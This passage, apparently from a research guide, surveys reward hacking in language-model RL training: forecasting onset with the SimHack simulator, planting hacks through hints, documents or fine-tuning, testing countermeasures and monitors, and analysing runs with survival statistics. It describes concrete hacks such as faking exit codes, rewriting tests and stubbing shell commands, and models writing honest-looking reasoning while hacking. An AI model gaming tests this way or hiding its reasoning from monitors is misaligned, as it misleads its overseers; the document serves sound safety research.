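A simulator can include that competition. *SimHack*, by researchers at the University of Illinois and Google, draws on 325 real runs, which cover 33 training recipes and about 75,000 training steps. The runs took roughly 9,000 hours on Nvidia A100 chips. A recipe means the starting model, the order of the training puzzles, and settings such as the learning rate and the number of rollouts per puzzle. All but 20 of the runs used the `run_tests()` loophole. Those 20 used a prompt that shows the example tests, so a program can earn full reward by hard-coding their answers.

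Runs of the same training recipe start hacking at different times, so the aim is to predict a distribution of onset times rather than a single step. The simulator replaces the model's billions of weights with three probabilities for each puzzle: the chances that an attempt is correct, a hack, or anything else. It runs by repeating a short cycle.

To set its starting probabilities, the researchers have the untrained model answer every puzzle many times (1,024 times each for the `run_tests()` loophole) and measure the shares of the three outcomes.

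At each simulated step, the recipe determines which puzzles come up and how many attempts each one gets. The simulator draws the outcomes at random,

$$B_{i,t} \sim \text{Multinomial}(G_{i,t},\, S_{i,t})$$

where $S_{i,t}$ holds the three probabilities for puzzle $i$ at step $t$, $G_{i,t}$ is the number of attempts and $B_{i,t}$ is the resulting count of each outcome. This is like rolling a loaded three-sided die 16 times. A puzzle with a 0.1% chance of a hack will usually produce none, so late discovery arises in the simulation the way it does in training.

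The counts then change the probabilities of every puzzle:

$$S_{t+1} \propto \alpha_\theta(B_t) \odot S_t + \beta_\theta(B_t)$$

The factor $\alpha_\theta$ strengthens or weakens existing tendencies, and $\beta_\theta$ adds new ones. Each outcome counts in proportion to its advantage, as in GRPO. For each puzzle, the simulator also learns a few numbers for how strongly its outcomes influence other puzzles and a few more for how strongly it responds to theirs. This lets a hack that succeeds on one puzzle spread to puzzles on which the model has never tried it.

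The working version updates the log-odds of each behaviour relative to "anything else", with momentum to smooth the changes from step to step. It tracks only how far training has moved the log-odds from their starting values. That distance is zero at first, so the multiplying term contributes nothing and the additive term has to produce the first change.

The researchers fit the simulator by choosing the parameters that make the step-by-step shares in a few real runs, called reference runs, as likely as possible. They then keep those parameters fixed, swap in the recipe and starting probabilities they want to study, and run the simulation 100 times.

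### How well the simulator predicts

In the main test, the researchers fitted the simulator to ten runs of Qwen3-0.6B with a single recipe. They then used it to predict runs of Qwen3-4B, a model nearly seven times as large, under eight recipes that differed in puzzle order, learning rate and number of rollouts. For comparison, they repeatedly split the ten real runs of each recipe in half and used five to predict the other five.

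| | Simulator | Five real runs |
|---|---|---|
| Average error in the median onset | 11.3% | 23.5% |
| Rank correlation across the recipes | 0.85 | 0.67 |
| Error score for the 20th percentile of onset (lower is better) | 0.079 | 0.083 |

The simulation surprisingly predicted the model better than five real runs did, partly because of how the test was designed. When ten runs are split into two groups of five, one group tends to fall above the middle of the ten and the other below it, so the distance between the groups is about twice the distance from either group to the middle. A forecast that always hit the middle of the ten runs would have about half the error of the five-run forecast, or roughly 12%. The simulator's 11.3% error is about as low as this test could show. A forecast from ten real runs would be better than one from five.

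One of the eight recipes probably contributes nothing to the comparison. Its learning rate is 0.00003, less than half the usual 0.00007, and both methods have exactly zero error on it for both the median and the 20th percentile. The researchers record any run that never reaches 50% hacking as having its onset at the last step. If none of this recipe's ten runs reached onset, they would all have the same recorded onset, and both methods would match it perfectly. This is an inference from the zeros, but it's hard to see how else ten random runs could agree so exactly. Without this recipe, the average errors over the other seven are 12.9% and 26.9%. Including it also raises the rank correlations, since both methods easily place it last.

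If this reading is right, the zeros count somewhat in the simulator's favor, because it was trained only on runs with the usual learning rate and still predicted no hacking under the slower recipe. But we can't tell from the simulator or the ten real runs when a model trained with that recipe would start to hack in a longer run.

The savings in computing time depend on how many recipes a team wants to compare. The ten reference runs of the small model took about 133 GPU-hours, and one run of the larger model takes about 49. Five real runs of each of the eight recipes would take about 1,960 GPU-hours. For a single recipe, five real runs would take about 245, so the savings are smaller.

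These figures also leave out the computing time needed to estimate the starting probabilities. With 992 puzzles and 1,024 answers to each, the researchers needed about a million answers from the larger model, ten times as many as a 400-step run with 256 rollouts per step. They don't report how much computing time this took. If generating answers takes a fifth of the computing time in a training run, these would have taken around 200 GPU-hours, more than the reference runs. The team needs to do this only once for each starting model, and further simulations run on ordinary processors with very little computation.

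### What moves the date

In the real runs in *SimHack*, onset was sensitive to choices unrelated to the loophole, including the number of rollouts per puzzle and the order of the puzzles. Training on the easiest puzzles first, a common way to help a model learn, led to an earlier onset than many of the other orders. The researchers suggest that this order leaves the hard puzzles for the end, where correct answers are rare and compete little with a hack.

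The researchers designed the four orders that delayed onset by 96.6% on average, choosing them because the simulator predicted late hacking. Across these and the four ordinary orders, the predicted and actual onset dates had a rank correlation of 0.79. With the designed orders, the models also solved 4.7% more puzzles honestly before onset, in relative terms.

The simulator's learned numbers also show which puzzles hacking spreads from most easily. In the environment with visible examples, ordinary wrong programs often passed the examples by chance, and clear hard-coding was much rarer. Yet hard-coding eventually took over, and it appears in the sample answers to the puzzles that the simulator ranked as most influential. Someone who looked only at the most frequent failures before training would have focused on the accidental passes instead of the hard-coding.

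### Where the forecasts stop working

A team can use this kind of simulator only if the reference runs come from the same environment as the new run. The new recipe must also draw on the same pool of puzzles, because the simulator stores separate numbers for each puzzle. Someone must be able to label which rollouts are hacks, which requires knowing the loophole. An unknown hack would go into the "anything else" category. All of the evidence comes from two small models of one family and from single answers of at most 1,536 tokens.

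Long episodes make it impractical to measure the starting probabilities. Making 1,024 attempts at each of 992 tasks would take as many episodes as training Zhang and colleagues' agent for about 4,000 updates. With far fewer attempts, a team would record zero for most of the rare hacks it is worried about.

The study also reports no score for how well the simulator predicts when nearly all untreated runs will have hacked, which a team testing a countermeasure needs to know. It checks the median and the 20th percentile instead, because it aims to estimate how long a model can train before hacking becomes likely.

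### Choosing the run length

Suppose a team sets its run length at the median time when untreated runs start to hack. Half of the untreated runs would still be clean at that point, so a countermeasure that has no effect would produce one clean run out of one 50% of the time and three out of three 12.5% of the time. If the team sets the run length at the 90th percentile instead, those chances fall to 10% and 0.1%.

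A late percentile is hard to estimate from a few runs, but the latest onset of hacking among them is a usable substitute. If $n$ untreated runs have all hacked, another run of the same recipe is equally likely to fall anywhere in their order, so the probability that it hacks later than all of them is $1/(n+1)$. That is one in six for five runs and one in eleven for ten, so the latest of ten onsets is close to a 90th percentile. This holds whatever the shape of the distribution.

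The following procedure rests on these calculations and is not a published protocol.

1. Fix the onset rule before training, and log the first rewarded hack and the steps at which hacks pass 5% and 50% of rollouts. A long gap between these dates means that the result will depend on the rule.
2. Plan the untreated runs at the full length of the real training run, with its learning-rate schedule, and change only the random seed. Forecasts from exposure or from a simulator can help to decide whether this length is likely to be enough.
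3. Train at least five untreated runs, and ten if the budget allows, and continue each one until it passes the onset rule or reaches the planned end.
4. Take the latest onset as the minimum length for the treated runs. Multiply it by the largest delay the study should be able to detect, up to the length of the real training run.
5. Keep everything else the same in the treated runs. If the number of rollouts, the learning rate or the order of the tasks changes, the old onset dates no longer apply.

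Suppose the team from the opening example, whose agent never hacks before step 90, trains ten untreated runs on a 400-step plan. The runs start to hack at steps 92, 97, 101, 104, 108, 114, 121, 133, 152 and 196 (numbers invented for this example). The median onset is step 111, when five of the ten runs have not yet hacked, and the latest is step 196. To detect a countermeasure that only doubles the time to onset, as the chosen puzzle orders nearly did in SimHack, the team would have to train the treated runs for 392 steps, almost the whole plan.

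If the team can run only 245 steps, a quarter more than the latest onset at step 196, it should keep the 400-step cosine schedule and stop early. At step 196, the learning rate is about half its peak on that schedule but only about a tenth of its peak on a 245-step one, which might be too low for a late hack to ever spread.

Some untreated runs may reach the planned end without hacking. If three out of ten do, the team knows the onset steps only up to about the 70th percentile. SimHack enters such runs as if hacking began at the last step. Here that would put the 90th percentile at the end of the run, so the estimate would only reflect the run length the team had chosen. If the last step is 400, the accurate entry is "later than step 400". The team can then extend those runs or accept a weaker test.

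## Planting a hack to bring discovery forward

If a team sees no reward hacking in its untreated runs and can't run longer ones, it can plant a hack so that the model finds it early. Planting gives a rare hack the head start that the more common words had in Prime Intellect's experiments.

Researchers plant hacks in four main ways. The mildest is to hint at the loophole in the prompt. They can also train the model on documents that describe the hack, mix examples of hacking into its earlier fine-tuning, or start from a model that already hacks.

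### A testbed where hacking hardly started

*Investigating reward hacking*, from the non-profit research group EleutherAI, shows why researchers resort to planting hacks. The group built about 750 coding problems with 26 kinds of exploit. Each kind has its own flawed checker, and a secure checker also scores every answer, so the gap between the two scores measures hacking. In the simplest exploit, an answer earns reward for containing a particular comment. In one of the hardest, the checker computes the expected outputs from the same inputs it passes to the model's code, so the code can swap those inputs for cases with known answers.

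The problem descriptions already contained veiled hints, written to look like specifications, logs or error messages. The researchers trained Qwen3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters, both on single answers and on several turns with feedback on the first attempt. They also varied the mix of exploits and the training settings. The models learned to hack very slowly, if at all. In the run the post shows, the gap rose about a fifth as fast as the reward, and many of the answers behind it were genuine attempts with bugs that a weak checker missed. The models learned to hack faster when the prompt told them to look for hacks, but the researchers considered this too unlike ordinary training to study.

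EleutherAI suspects that the Qwen3 family is slow to transfer hacking from one problem to another. But Wong and colleagues' Qwen3-4B model was hacking by about step 100. The environments may matter more than the model family. In their LeetCode environment, one trick works on every puzzle. If EleutherAI's 26 exploits are spread evenly across its 750 problems, each works on about 29, so a trick that earns reward on one problem earns nothing on most others. EleutherAI did not test this explanation.

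### Hinting at the loophole in the prompt

The fullest public study of hints is *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026), from the AI Security Institute (AISI), a UK government research body. The researchers trained two open Olmo models and two of OpenAI's open GPT-OSS models on difficult programming problems. Three hacks worked on every problem: ending the program with the exit code for success, returning an object that counts as equal to anything, and adding a configuration file that changes the test report to "passed".

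The prompt described these hacks and asked the model not to use them, but all four models still learned to hack in most of the training settings. The descriptions ranged from subtle hints to full code, and detailed ones in plain English led to hacking most consistently. The researchers also trained the smallest Olmo model with six versions of the closing instruction, from forbidding the hacks to requesting them. It learned to hack under all six, soonest when the prompt requested hacking and latest when the prompt forbade it.

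Hints also vary in how hard they are to use. *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025) describes maths training in which the prompt contains the correct answer. When the researchers replaced the answer with a small calculation, such as 3×3+3 for 12, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct took longer to learn the hack.

The easier hint also made the hack harder to catch. A monitor that read the model's reasoning caught hacks that used a complicated hint but missed those that copied a plain answer. A team that plants an obvious hint to save training steps could therefore reject a monitor that would have caught a hack the model had to work out for itself.

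### Training on documents that describe the hack

In November 2025, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic published *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, which used both hints and documents to teach models about hacks. According to Golechha and colleagues, some models' prompts explained the hacks. Other models first trained on synthetic documents, such as invented news articles, blog posts and research papers, that presented the hacks as ordinary facts about the world. The models then trained on coding environments that Anthropic used for its own products, and they learned to hack.

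The documents were meant to help Claude discover reward hacks. According to *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* (Yudelson and Ivanov, 2026), Anthropic reportedly found it very hard to get Claude to do this without documents or prompting.

Golechha and colleagues repeated the document method with open models. They generated about 70,000 documents and trained all four models on them for two passes, or about 150 million tokens. They then briefly trained the models to follow instructions and started reinforcement learning with no hints in the prompt. When asked general questions about reward hacking, the document-trained models mentioned the three specific hacks in 25% to 30% of answers, compared with 0% to 7% for the original models. But before reinforcement learning, and without hints, the document-trained models very rarely hacked, and the original models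 never did.

That tiny rate was enough for the two Olmo models, which learned to hack in both of their runs, but neither GPT-OSS model learned to hack in either of its two runs. The researchers also had to encourage exploration in the document-trained models, partly by using more rollouts per problem. Documents alone therefore don't guarantee early discovery. In another set of runs, a configuration mistake left the hints in the prompt after document training, and all four models learned to hack.

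Documents can change how a model behaves as well as when it discovers the hack. *Shallow Beliefs* compared hints with documents in Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, a larger model from Meta, using about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking as acceptable. Nearly every document-trained run was hacking after 10 to 15 steps, sooner and more reliably than the runs without documents. Both groups ended at a hacking rate of about 100%. But the document-trained hackers scored between 0.37 and 0.55 on a set of tests for broader misbehaviour, such as blackmail and framing a colleague, while the others scored between 0.25 and 0.36. One inoculation prompt also became unreliable when the model had been trained on the documents.

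Anthropic's team limited such side effects by mixing the documents with ordinary text. *Shallow Beliefs* reports that only one collection left the model's initial misalignment unchanged, in a mixture where 1% of the documents described reward hacking. The AISI researchers used undiluted documents, and two of their four models became more misaligned before reinforcement learning began.

### The effect of a KL penalty

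Golechha and colleagues also varied the KL penalty, which discourages the model from drifting away from the starting model. The penalty is based on Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The main runs used penalty weights of 0, 0.005 or 0.02. Lower weights led to faster hacking, but hacking emerged in most runs at every weight.

The penalty also changed the models' written reasoning. With no penalty, Olmo 32B usually reasoned openly about the hack before using it. With a penalty of 0.02, it often wrote about solving the problem honestly and then hacked. A June 2026 follow-up by UK AISI found the same difference with three random seeds. In Qwen-2.5-32B, with one seed, the reasoning didn't match the answer about 70% of the time without the penalty and nearly always with it. The researchers currently think this happens because the penalty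 applies to every token, which pushes the reasoning back toward the honest style of the starting model, while the reward still favours the hack. When they applied the penalty only to the final code, the mismatch roughly halved.

A monitor that reads the model's reasoning should therefore perform worse when a KL penalty is on. Testing it on a planted hack with the penalty off is weak evidence of how well it will work in a real run that uses the penalty.

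### Mixing hacking examples into earlier fine-tuning

Researchers can also plant a hack with fine-tuning examples that show the model using it, instead of documents that describe it. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) planted a hack this way almost by accident. Its task is a puzzle in which the model must combine several numbers to reach a target. The model receives one file for its solution and another with the test, and it can edit both. It can hack by changing the target in the solution file or by rewriting the test so that it always passes. The researchers can check the arithmetic exactly, so they know how often the model really solves the puzzle.

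Eight models were first trained by reinforcement learning alone. Only two, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, learned to hack. The other six improved at the real task.

They collected solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini for fine-tuning the models and kept the 15,599 that passed the test. About 1.2% of these, or roughly 190, were hacks that o4-mini had produced without any instruction to cheat. After fine-tuning, the models that had not previously learned to hack did so close to 0% of the time at the start of reinforcement learning. But Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B began to exploit the test within about 100 steps. Their hacking rates peaked at 80% to 90% during training and exceeded 96% in the final evaluation. Llama 3.1 8B never learned the hack, and two smaller models stayed below 20%. Each curve appears to come from a single run.

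Fine-tuning also taught the models a lot of honest arithmetic, which could have caused the change instead of the hacks. To test this, the researchers removed every hack from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's fine-tuning data and ran the same reinforcement learning. Hacking stayed near zero throughout, which is good evidence that the roughly 190 hack examples were responsible.

In another experiment, the researchers fixed the fine-tuning set at 2,000 examples and made 5%, 10% or 20% of them hacks. With 5%, hacking generally started later and ended at a lower rate than with 10% or 20%. They attribute this to the share of hacks alone, but when the set size is fixed, a larger share also means more hacks. Comparing their two experiments gives better support for their explanation. Llama 3.2 3B stayed below 20% hacking when trained on roughly 190 hacks among 15,599 examples, but reached about 80% when trained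 on only 100 among 2,000.

Planting can also reduce hacking if the honest examples teach the task well. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct hacked about 60% of the time after reinforcement learning alone. In the fixed-size experiment, what seems to be the same model levelled off at about 19% when 5% of the planted examples were hacks. The two figures come from different measurements, but a difference this large is consistent with the idea that practising honest solutions makes the model less likely to learn the hack.

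EleutherAI also turned to fine-tuning after its reinforcement learning stalled. It trained four models for ten passes on 371 examples covering 13 kinds of exploit, then tested them on the other 13. Qwen3 32B and GPT-OSS 20B each found about 35% of the new exploits when the prompt asked them to look. Without that request, GPT-OSS 20B still used exploits in about 25% of cases, and Qwen3 32B in fewer than 5%. Fine-tuning mostly made the models more reliable at exploits they could already find when asked.

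EleutherAI speculates that the weak effect on Qwen is connected to its slow learning in the earlier runs, but those runs used Qwen models of other sizes and no GPT-OSS model. Results on GPT-OSS also differed by method. The GPT-OSS models in the AISI runs did not start hacking after reading documents, but GPT-OSS 20B readily applied the worked examples to new exploits. A planting method that works on one model may fail on another, so researchers have to confirm that the untreated planted runs hack.

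### Countermeasures against a planted hack

Khalifa and colleagues then used the planted hack to compare countermeasures on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the model they had most easily induced to hack. The countermeasures included two warning prompts that forbade the model to change the test, one more strictly than the other. They also included penalties that subtracted 0.25, 0.50 or 0.75 from the reward of 1 that a hack earns.

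| Countermeasure | Hacking | Real success on the puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| Mild warning in the prompt | below 20% | settles near 40% |
| Strict warning in the prompt | below 20% | falls to zero |
| Penalty for hacks | below 20%, lowest with the largest penalty | recovers and keeps improving |
| Inoculation prompt | near 100% with the prompt, almost none without it | falls early, then partly recovers |
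| Removing the hacks before fine-tuning | near zero | about 78%, the highest |

The penalty worked better than a simple calculation suggests. With a penalty of 0.75, a hack still earns 0.25, while a failed honest attempt earns nothing. GRPO rescales rewards within each group, so on a puzzle that no honest attempt solves, a lone hack gets the same advantage as it would without a penalty. The penalty helps on puzzles that the model sometimes solves, because a correct answer earns more than a hack. These puzzles are fairly easy for the model, and a penalty of this size might do much less on problems it almost never solves.

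The penalty also had an ideal monitor in this test. Every hack in this environment requires editing a protected part of a file, so a simple file comparison detects all of them.

Removing the planted hacks worked best, but unlike the other countermeasures, it undoes the planting. The same model had not hacked in reinforcement learning before the planting either. The clean run shows that the hack came from the examples, but it doesn't rule out the model finding a hack of its own in a longer run.

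The inoculation prompt of Khalifa and colleagues tells the model that the test file has a loophole and explains how to use it, much like the prompts other researchers use to plant a hack. Hacking almost disappeared when the prompt was removed for testing. A team that plants a hack with a hint and then tests without it could therefore see a model that appears honest, even if the team used no countermeasure. The team should also measure hacking with the hint in place, in both treated and untreated runs.

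### Starting from a model that already hacks

A team can skip discovery by starting with a model that already hacks. It can fine-tune the hack into the model, as the researchers did in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, or reuse someone else's model. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) used two hacking models that Redwood Research, an AI safety group, had trained on coding tasks. Both responded more strongly than the original models did to what the researchers had led them to believe about the grader, so a model that already hacks can differ from its original in more than its use of one hack.

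Yudelson and Ivanov took a model that had already learned to hack and, partway through training, added a prompt that called hacking unsafe and completely unacceptable. They wanted to see whether disobeying the prompt would make the model misbehave more broadly. Reward and hacking dropped briefly, then rose again. If they had stopped training during the dip, the prompt would have looked effective.

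The opposite error is also possible, because a penalty that would have prevented a hack from becoming a habit can fail on a model that already hacks all the time. If all 16 rollouts in a group hack and the monitor penalizes all of them, the group gives the model no push away from hacking. At a hacking rate of 99.9%, only 1.6% of groups contain a rollout that doesn't hack, compared with about 81% at a rate of 90%. A team that wants to know whether a penalty can stop a hack from spreading should start well below saturation.

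### What planting cannot test

Planting a hack tests whether a countermeasure stops it from spreading, but not whether the countermeasure affects discovery, because the researchers have already supplied the hack. This limitation matters most for changes that affect how widely a model explores, such as the KL penalty. UK AISI cites earlier work in which a KL term that made up only 1% of the training loss was enough to limit exploration.

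A planted run can also understate how strongly a KL penalty resists the hack. If we simplify by treating the hack as a single choice, raising its probability from $p_0$ to 1 gives a KL divergence of $\ln(1/p_0)$, which is 11.5 for a hack that starts at one in 100,000 and 3.0 for one planted at 5%. With the same penalty coefficient, the penalty is almost four times as large for the unplanted hack.

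The planted hack may also differ from the one that a long run would find. In *Countdown-Code*, the 7B model that learned from examples almost always rewrote the test. The 3B model that learned by reinforcement learning alone left the test untouched and changed the target number to one it could reach. The models also differ in size, so training may not explain the whole difference, but o4-mini's hacks included rewritten tests, the method the 7B model settled on. A monitor that checks only the test file would catch every hack by the 7B model but none by the 3B model.

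Yudelson and Ivanov found a wider variety of hacks without planting any. They trained GPT-OSS 120b and Kimi K2.5, a large model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, on many different coding environments, introduced in an order meant to encourage exploration. GPT-OSS learned to replace the program that runs shell commands with a dummy that always reports success. The researchers had designed that environment so that no single hack would work on every task, yet both models found one that did, which nobody could have planted because nobody knew about it. That hack had not become dominant when training ended, but the researchers think it might have in a longer run.

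These results also show that planting isn't always necessary. Yudelson and Ivanov say their models found the first hacks fairly easily, although Kimi never found one in an environment based on software repair.

### Pairing planted runs with long unplanted runs

The sensible design uses planted runs to test whether the countermeasure stops spread, and a few long unplanted runs to see which hacks the model finds by itself. Suppose a team trains agents for 300 steps, and hacking has never appeared in its shorter pilots. It could train five treated and five untreated runs of 60 steps from the same planted model, then add three treated and three untreated runs of 300 steps from the original model. That comes to 2,400 steps, compared with 3,000 for ten unplanted runs at full length, all of which might stay clean. (This design and its numbers are an illustration, not a published protocol.)

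The planted hack should be common enough to take off well within the short runs, but rare enough that it still has to spread. The formula fitted by Lyu and colleagues predicts onset at step 60 when the model starts with about 4.5 rewarded hacks per 256 responses, or just under 2%. This is only a starting point, so the team should try two or three amounts in untreated runs and keep the smallest that reliably works. It should also prepare a version of the model with the same fine-tuning but no hacks, as Khalifa and colleagues did, to separate the effect of the hack from that of the extra training.

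The planting method should also not interfere with the countermeasure being tested. Hints are a poor choice for testing inoculation prompts, because both put text about the hack in the prompt. Documents that praise hacking could distort tests of any countermeasure that depends on how the model regards hacking. For testing a monitor penalty, a small share of worked examples is probably the safest method, and the examples should cover several forms of the hack.

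| Planted runs | Long unplanted runs | What the team should conclude or do |
|---|---|---|
| Untreated runs hack, treated runs stay clean | Untreated runs find the same hack, treated runs stay clean | The countermeasure stops the hack in both settings |
| Untreated runs hack, treated runs stay clean | Untreated runs find a different hack | Plant the new hack and repeat the short runs |
| Untreated runs hack, treated runs stay clean | No run hacks | The countermeasure stops the planted hack from spreading, but its effect on discovery is unknown |
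| Treated and untreated runs hack | Any result | The countermeasure fails against this hack, unless the model was already hacking nearly all the time at the start |
| No run hacks | Any result | The planting failed, so use more examples or a stronger method |

Three untreated long runs are too few to measure how often the model hacks, but they have a good chance of revealing a hack that the model finds often. If each run has a 50% chance of finding a hack within 300 steps, at least one will do so 87.5% of the time. If the chance is 10%, this falls to 27%. The long runs should therefore be as long as the real training run, and the team should read their rewarded answers for any behaviour that the planted examples did not include.

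## Comparing treated and untreated runs when some never hack

Whether a team plants a hack or waits for one, it ends up with treated and untreated runs to compare. Some runs started hacking, at different steps, and others were still clean when training stopped. Each group's average hacking rate at the last step therefore depends heavily on how long training lasted.

### One countermeasure, three conclusions

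Suppose a team trains five models without a countermeasure and five with it. In this invented example, the untreated runs start to hack at steps 82, 86, 90, 104 and 140, with a median of 90. The countermeasure multiplies each onset step by 2.5 and has no other effect, so the treated runs start to hack at steps 205, 215, 225, 260 and 350. The table shows what the team would see if it stopped the same runs at step 60, 200 or 400 without changing the learning-rate schedule.

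| Last step | Untreated runs that hacked | Treated runs that hacked | Likely conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | No hacking, so nothing to compare |
| 200 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 | The countermeasure prevents hacking |
| 400 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | The countermeasure only delays hacking |

The 60-step study is harmless if the team notices that its untreated runs are also clean. The 200-step study is more dangerous because its conclusion is wrong even though it has a proper comparison group and a large difference between the groups.

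Even with the 400-step study, the team gets the right answer only by comparing onset. The countermeasure delays the median onset from step 90 to step 225, which would be enough to protect a 150-step training run. By step 400, though, nearly every rollout in both groups is a hack, so a team comparing only final hacking rates would conclude that the countermeasure does nothing.

The final hack rate misleads because a hack usually goes from rare to common within a few dozen steps, so the rate at a fixed step mostly shows whether hacking began before that step. A run that started to hack at step 82 and one that started at step 160 look the same at step 200. Comparing times to onset preserves the difference. The final rate is more useful for hacks that grow gradually.

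### Runs that end clean

A run that ends without hacking has no onset step to record, which makes times to onset awkward to analyse. The team knows only that hacking, if it ever started, would start after the last step. Statisticians call such an observation censored.

Medical researchers have the same problem with patients who are still alive when a study ends. Clark, Bradburn and colleagues (2003), in *Survival Analysis Part I*, give two reasons why such data need special methods, and both apply to reward hacking. Some patients' survival times are unknown, and the known times are usually skewed, with many early events and a few late ones.

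Censored runs can end in very different states. Wang and colleagues added known quirks to an AI judge, and in two of their runs hacking never began. In both, the reward with the bonus stayed fairly close to the clean score until training ended, so the model showed little sign of exploiting the quirk. Prime Intellect's "Tuesday" run also ended before onset, but the word was already in 47.7% of stories. Because both kinds of run count as censored, a paper should also report the hacking rate at the last step of each censored run.

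Dropping the runs that never hack makes hacking look earlier than it is, because it removes the latest onsets from the data. Recording a run's last step as its onset, as *SimHack* does for runs that never reach 50% hacking, has the same effect.

### A Kaplan–Meier curve by hand

The Kaplan–Meier curve, which Edward Kaplan and Paul Meier published in 1958, uses each run for as long as the team watched it. It estimates the share of runs that are still clean at each step $t$:

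$$\hat S(t) = \prod_{t_i \le t}\left(1 - \frac{d_i}{n_i}\right)$$

Here $t_i$ is a step at which at least one run started to hack, $d_i$ is the number of runs that started at that step, and $n_i$ is the number of runs that were still clean and still training just before it. *Methods to Analyse Time-to-Event Data* explains that the events determine the intervals, so the team doesn't choose them in advance.

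This example of eight treated runs also uses invented numbers. Four runs start to hack, at steps 120, 190, 240 and 330. Two stop early, at steps 160 and 300, because the team loses its computing time, and neither has hacked by then. The last two reach the planned end at step 400 without hacking.

| Step | What happens | Runs still at risk | Share that stays clean at this step | Estimated share still clean |
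|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | one run hacks | 8 | 7/8 | 87.5% |
| 160 | one clean run stops | 7 | no change | 87.5% |
| 190 | one run hacks | 6 | 5/6 | 72.9% |
| 240 | one run hacks | 5 | 4/5 | 58.3% |
| 300 | one clean run stops | 4 | no change | 58.3% |
| 330 | one run hacks | 3 | 2/3 | 38.9% |
| 400 | two clean runs stop | 2 | no change | 38.9% |

The estimated share of runs still clean at step 400 is 38.9%. Counting the two interrupted runs as clean would give 4 of 8, or 50%, and dropping them would give 2 of 6, or 33%. The curve first falls below 50% at step 330, which is the estimated median onset. If the team had entered each clean run's last step as its onset, the median would have been step 270.

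The drops get bigger after clean runs leave the study, because each remaining run then counts for more. The first onset lowers the curve by 12.5 percentage points and the last by 19. The standard error at step 400, from the usual Greenwood formula, is about 20 points, so a rough 95% interval is about zero to 78%. Eight runs give a readable curve but a very imprecise estimate of how many models will stay clean.

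The method also assumes that the reason a run stopped is unrelated to how likely it was to hack. This holds when a run loses computing time at random, but not when it is stopped because its score on the real task has levelled off, since a model whose honest progress has stalled is more likely to start hacking. The curve would then treat a run that was about to hack like any other clean run, making the countermeasure look better than it is.

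### How many runs a comparison needs

With few runs, the simplest comparison is to count how many in each group hacked and apply Fisher's exact test. Its p-value is the probability that chance alone would split the hacked runs between the groups at least as unevenly as observed. With three runs per group, there are 20 ways to choose which three of the six runs are treated. If every untreated run hacked and no treated run did, only two of the 20 ways are this uneven (the observed one and its mirror image), so the two-sided p-value is 2/20, or 0.10. Because no split is more uneven, this test can never reach the conventional threshold of 0.05 with three runs per group.

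| Runs per group | Fisher's p if all untreated runs hack and no treated run does | Highest true hacking rate that fits zero hacks in the treated group |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.10 | 63% |
| 4 | 0.029 | 53% |
| 5 | 0.008 | 45% |
| 10 | 0.00001 | 26% |

The last column gives an upper limit on how often treated runs hack. A p-value of 0.008 is good evidence that the countermeasure changes something by that step, but it doesn't show that the countermeasure nearly always works. If each treated run had a 26% chance of hacking, ten runs would all stay clean about 5% of the time, so zero hacks in ten runs can't rule out a rate that high. A team would need 59 clean runs to bring the limit down to 5%.

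A single hacked run in the treated group can also change the result substantially when groups are small. With five runs per group and every untreated run hacking, one hacked treated run raises the p-value from 0.008 to 0.048, and two raise it to 0.17. In the counts published by Wong and colleagues, all ten untreated runs on the standard puzzles hacked, compared with four of ten under perfect screening, which gives a p-value of 0.011. Six of ten runs hacked on the easier puzzles, and comparing them with the untreated runs on the standard puzzles gives a p-value of 0.087.

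Wong and colleagues also compared onset times on the two sets of puzzles and reported a p-value below 0.001, although that comparison may include their runs with monitors too. Their average delay of 70 steps is probably too low if it covers only the runs that hacked, because it then leaves out the runs that went longest without hacking.

Onset times carry more information than counts of hacked runs, as a second version of the main example shows. The untreated onsets in the first version were fairly close together, but the differences between groups of repeated runs in *SimHack* suggest a wider spread, something like 54, 72, 90, 112 and 150 (a rough calculation). The treated onsets are again 2.5 times as late, at 135, 180, 225, 280 and 375. By step 200, all five untreated runs and two of the treated runs have hacked, and Fisher's test on these counts gives a p-value of 0.17. But only one treated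 onset (135) comes before an untreated one (150). Of the 252 ways to divide ten runs into two groups of five, only four give an order at least this lopsided, so a test based on order gives a p-value of 0.016.

The standard method for comparing whole curves is the log-rank test. At each onset, it compares the number of untreated runs that hacked with the number expected if the countermeasure had no effect. In the first version of the example, five of the ten runs that are clean just before the onset at step 82 are untreated, so the expected number is 0.5. At step 86 it is 4/9. The expected numbers across all onsets add up to 1.77, but five untreated runs hacked, which is about 3.1 standard deviations more than expected.

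To plan a study, a team can use Schoenfeld's formula, which comes from the design of medical trials. It is stated in terms of the hazard, which here means the chance of onset per step among runs that are still clean. For two groups, with a share $p$ of the runs in one of them and a hazard ratio HR between them, the required number of observed onsets is

$$D = \frac{(z_{1-\alpha/2} + z_{1-\beta})^2}{p(1-p)\,(\ln \mathrm{HR})^2}$$

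The two $z$ values are 1.96 for a two-sided threshold of 0.05 and 0.84 for an 80% chance of detecting the effect. With equal groups, detecting a halved hazard takes about 66 onsets, and detecting a fivefold cut takes about 13. *Phase angle as a prognostic nutritional marker for survival in nasopharyngeal carcinoma* applies the formula to a hazard ratio of 2.5 and gets about 37 deaths.

These figures count onsets, and the total number of runs needed is larger because some runs never hack. *Empirical Comparison of Win Ratio and Joint Frailty Models* plans a heart-failure trial by dividing the required number of events by the average chance that a patient has one, and the same division works here. Suppose the runs are long enough for 95% of the untreated ones to hack. A treatment that halves the hazard would leave 22% of the treated runs clean, so an average of 86% of runs across the two groups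 would hack, and the team would need about 39 runs per group. If the treatment cut the hazard fivefold, the team would need about 10 per group.

| Effect on the hazard | Onsets needed | Runs per group |
|---|---|---|
| Halved | 66 | 39 |
| Cut fivefold | 13 | 10 |

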